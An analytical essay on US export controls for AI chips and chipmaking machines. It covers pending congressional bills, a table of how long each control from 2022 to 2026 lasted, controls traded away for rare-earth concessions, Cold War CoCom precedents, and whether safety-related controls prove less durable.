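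Tim Scott backed the three bills for the first time on 3 December, shortly before Huang testified to Scott's committee (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The committee handles export controls, and Scott's was the last approval negotiators needed, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Both chambers must then pass it and the president must sign it.

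AI Overwatch now includes language from Senator Dave McCormick on Chinese firms' use of chips in foreign data centres, which is the concern behind the Remote Access Security Act. Negotiators softened MATCH by replacing a complete ban on ASML servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for American permission. The June letter also asked for penalties on distillation, but none of the three bills is reported to contain them.

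This coalition predated the Megaspeed affair. Two of the three bills had passed committee with at most two votes against, and all three were in the Senate package four months before Huang resigned. But GAIN AI had got just as far in 2025, and failed at the last stage because the White House and NVIDIA opposed it. The affair probably mattered at that stage, since it made open opposition on NVIDIA's behalf embarrassing. It may be a weaker explanation for the timing of BIS's rule on rented computing, because a draft had surfaced in August.

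President Trump hasn't publicly settled his position. Banks describes the Blackwell ban as the president's own policy written into law. That is fair, because Trump excluded Blackwell when he allowed H200 sales. After the hearing, a White House spokesman said that America's most advanced chips must go to American companies and promised further action, but didn't endorse the bills. Trump had phoned Huang twice while Huang was out of the job, and supported his return. A veto seems unlikely to stop the bills, since Congress overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of the annual defence bill within days. He would have more influence over how his officials apply the law.

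Public opinion leans towards restriction. In a survey published on 3 December, 64% of Americans said chip trade policy should prioritise denying China a military advantage, while 24% preferred letting American firms sell abroad (IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026)). The first option was worded in terms of military danger. When the survey asked simply about strict limits on selling the best AI chips to China, 57% were in favour and 36% against.

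### How long each control has lasted

The table covers the main AI-related controls from 2022 to early December 2026. It splits the Diffusion Rule into its three parts because they served different purposes.

| Control | Form | Time in force | Main reason | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips for China, August 2022 | Letter, then rule | Over 4 years, continuing | Military use and lead time | Still in force, but looser for the H200 |
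| Chipmaking machines, October 2022 | Rule | Over 4 years, continuing | Military use and lead time | Still in force |
| Chips for companies with Chinese parents, November 2023 | Rule | 3 years, continuing | Evasion | Still in force |
| High-bandwidth memory, December 2024 | Rule | 2 years, continuing | Slowing China's AI chips | Still in force |
| Diffusion Rule: country caps, January 2025 | Rule | Never enforced, dropped after 4 months | Keeping the best AI with allies | New administration, after industry and allies objected |
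| Diffusion Rule: data centre security | Rule | The same | Theft and diversion | The same |
| Diffusion Rule: model weights | Rule | The same | Theft and misuse | The same |
| H20 chips, April 2025 | Letter | 3 months | Chinese supercomputers | Trade talks |
| Chip design software, May 2025 | Letter | About 5 weeks | Pressure in the trade dispute | Trade talks |
| Companies owned by listed firms, September 2025 | Rule | 6 weeks | Evasion of the Entity List | Suspended for a year in the trade truce |
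| Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Letter | 18 days | Foreign military intelligence | Promises by Anthropic |
| Rented computing, November 2026 | Rule | 2 weeks, continuing | Military use and evasion | Still in force |

For the H20, the table counts the time until the government promised to grant licences. NVIDIA still needs one for each sale, so the government could stop the sales again by refusing.

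### Trading a control for something else

In the spring of 2025, President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods and Beijing began requiring licences to export several rare earths. Washington stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20 AI chip and of chip design software. By August it had reversed both decisions, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of export controls in the Texas National Security Review.

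In September 2025, BIS extended its Entity List to any company at least half-owned by listed firms, which closed an easy way around the list. China responded in October with much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, both sides suspended their new measures for a year.

Jake Sullivan had worried in 2022 that China would use rare earths as leverage against export controls. The tactic worked in 2025 on controls that were only weeks or months old. Neither exchange changed the basic rules on chips and chipmaking machines, and the truce did not open China to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Beijing may care less about getting those older controls lifted, since it now wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

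How much an official would want in return depends on what they expect from AI. In the earlier illustrative calculation, someone who gave transformative AI a 5% chance put the net value of controls, including their military value, at 0.7 units. Someone who gives it a 50% chance would put it at:

100 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.5 − 10 = 43

Suppose China offers a rare earths deal worth 5 units in exchange for lifting the controls. The sceptic should accept and the believer should refuse, although both supported the controls the day before. An alliance that can pass a control may therefore still split when someone offers a good deal for lifting it.

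In September 2026, as Trump prepared to meet Xi again, leading Senate Democrats held a press conference to pressure him over his dealings with Xi. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes the argument over chips around the meeting. Writing the Blackwell ban into law would stop a president from trading it away alone, which is partly what AI Overwatch is meant to do.

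### When people stop believing the forecast

Transformer reports that several senior officials in the second Trump administration reject the idea that artificial general intelligence is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Within its first four months, the administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, which made most sense to people who expected AGI soon, but it kept the older chip rules. BIS had written those on military grounds, so officials who doubted the forecast still had a reason to keep them.

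The change of government makes this evidence harder to interpret. A president who disliked his predecessor's rules and heard complaints from NVIDIA, Oracle and the European Union might have dropped the Diffusion Rule even if he had expected superintelligence by 2027.

A missed date shouldn't by itself destroy the case for controls. Suppose an official is evenly split between two views. On the fast view, transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and on the slow view it has a 5% chance. If 2028 ends without it, the official's confidence in the fast view should fall from 50% to:

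(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

That is a real drop, but most of the case for caution remains. Politicians may react more strongly because opponents can quote the date. The February 2026 Brookings commentary on a supposed plateau shows that a few quiet months can quickly do damage. METR's evidence of faster progress came nine months later, but the Megaspeed affair, not that evidence, moved Congress.

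### Letters, rules and laws

A commerce secretary can quickly withdraw a letter imposing export controls. The letters on the H20, design software and Anthropic's models were all effectively undone within about three months. The controls in the August 2022 letter on NVIDIA's A100 and H100 lasted longer because BIS turned them into a rule six weeks later. Officials had already been working on that rule, and one told The Wire China that China's military exercises around Taiwan that August made the work more urgent, though the controls weren't a response to them.

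Imposing controls by letter also alienates lawmakers who favour them. In August 2026 a group of senators complained that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to AI models gave customers a reason to adopt Chinese open-weight ones instead (Senator Gillibrand's office (2026)).

A rule is more durable, but mostly against delay and confusion rather than against a hostile administration. The Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS lost interest in it. Officials who dislike a rule can also keep it but approve nearly every application, or fail to update it. Lawmakers accuse Lutnick's department of something similar for refusing to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

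Congress has not yet written any AI chip control into statute, so evidence about how long such a law might last has to come from other laws. The Trade Act of 1974 denied normal trade terms to Communist countries that restricted emigration. That provision remained law for Russia until 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. Laws can outlast the reasons for passing them, which is a problem for chip controls because a chip threshold goes out of date in a few years.

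Presidents can also put off enforcing a law. In 2024 Congress ordered the Chinese owner of TikTok to sell the app or leave the American market by January 2025. President Trump postponed enforcement for a year, until the companies completed a deal. A president who wanted to allow sales of Blackwell chips to China could likewise postpone enforcing a ban, though NVIDIA might not risk shipping them while the ban remained law.

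The 18-month limit on the Blackwell ban addresses outdated thresholds by making Congress decide again. If the president signs the bill this month, the ban will expire in June 2028, during a presidential campaign. Erich Grunewald estimated that a chip restriction takes one to two and a half years to show up in models, so the ban would expire at about the time its effects became visible. The ban mostly continues a restriction already in force, so its early months won't be much of a test.

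### What happened when allies had to agree

Controls on chipmaking machines need the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan. During the Cold War, the United States needed the cooperation of more countries, which it sought through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. From 1949, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of technology to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom was never a treaty, because some governments preferred not to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade.

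Members, including the United States, could ask for exceptions, and during the thaw of the 1970s they got thousands a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their missiles. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how other members asked for more exceptions as the United States did, and how some ignored the rules.

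Toshiba, the Japanese manufacturer, refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were breaching the controls by selling them similar ones. Toshiba and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, then breached the controls too, supplying equipment that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers. American investigators worked this out in 1987.

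Pressure on allies didn't always help. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American sanctions to European companies that were using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. They had lasted five months, about as long as the MATCH Act gives allies to comply.

CoCom lasted 45 years. Its members cheated and quarrelled, but they did not leave. They disbanded it in 1994 because the Soviet Union no longer existed, and two years later replaced it with a much looser forum that Russia joined. CoCom's history is therefore more a reason to worry about leakage than about collapse.

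The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The United States could absorb that loss because it was still years ahead. Its lead in AI models is measured in months, by the best estimates, so a loss a tenth as large would use up much of it.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that cooperation will be harder than it was under CoCom. The Soviet bloc accounted for at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Soviet army stood on NATO's border, but China does not directly threaten the Netherlands. CoCom's Paris meetings have no equivalent today, so governments announce their rules at different times and Chinese firms stock up in between. The paper also notes that Chinese firms make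 far better use of the technology they obtain than Soviet firms did.

These are strong points, with one important exception. Only a few companies make the critical chipmaking machines, so Washington needs only a handful of governments to cooperate. It also has more leverage, because foreign machines contain American parts and technology. But it has already had to give TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers for their factories in China to secure cooperation.

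The MATCH Act would test how much more allies will accept. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China. The 150-day period gives Chinese chipmakers time to stockpile as many machines as they can, as they did before earlier rules took effect. The servicing permit may then matter more than the sales ban, because stockpiled machines still need maintenance.

### Do safety-relevant controls end sooner?

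Four rows of the table are safety-relevant in a narrow sense, because they protect models or make AI work visible: data centre security, model weights, Anthropic's models and rented computing, which requires checks on customers. Three of those four have ended. Of the other eight, four have ended or been suspended. Safety-relevant controls seem to do worse, but the numbers are tiny. Seven of the twelve controls ended, so if someone picked four at random, the chance that at least three had ended would be:

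(35 × 5 + 35) ÷ 495 ≈ 42%

Even that makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the controls aren't independent. Two of the three failures were parts of one rule that an administration dropped in a single announcement. The result also depends on which controls count as safety-relevant. In a wider sense the chip and machine rules do, because denying chips to China limits who can build dangerous AI. Those rules have lasted longest.

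The table also leaves out controls that never began, and counting them may hurt the safety-relevant group's record most. In 2024 the Biden administration took a first step towards making American cloud companies report the names and internet addresses of their foreign customers, but left office without a binding rule. Location checks had no legal force in the years the table covers.

Security standards and customer checks might be fragile because they impose work on many American companies, while their benefit is a theft or an attack that doesn't happen. Few voters would miss them if the government stopped enforcing them. A chip ban costs a few sellers a lot, but it gives hawks a visible win over China.

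The Chip Security Act could be an exception. It passed committee 42 to 0, mostly because of concern about smuggling, and companies that sell chip tracking would gain from keeping it. But its support depends on Washington wanting to keep some chips from China. If a later president allowed Blackwell sales, the hawks and the tracking companies would lose much of their reason to defend location checks, and people who want to know where the world's compute is would have to defend the checks on their own.
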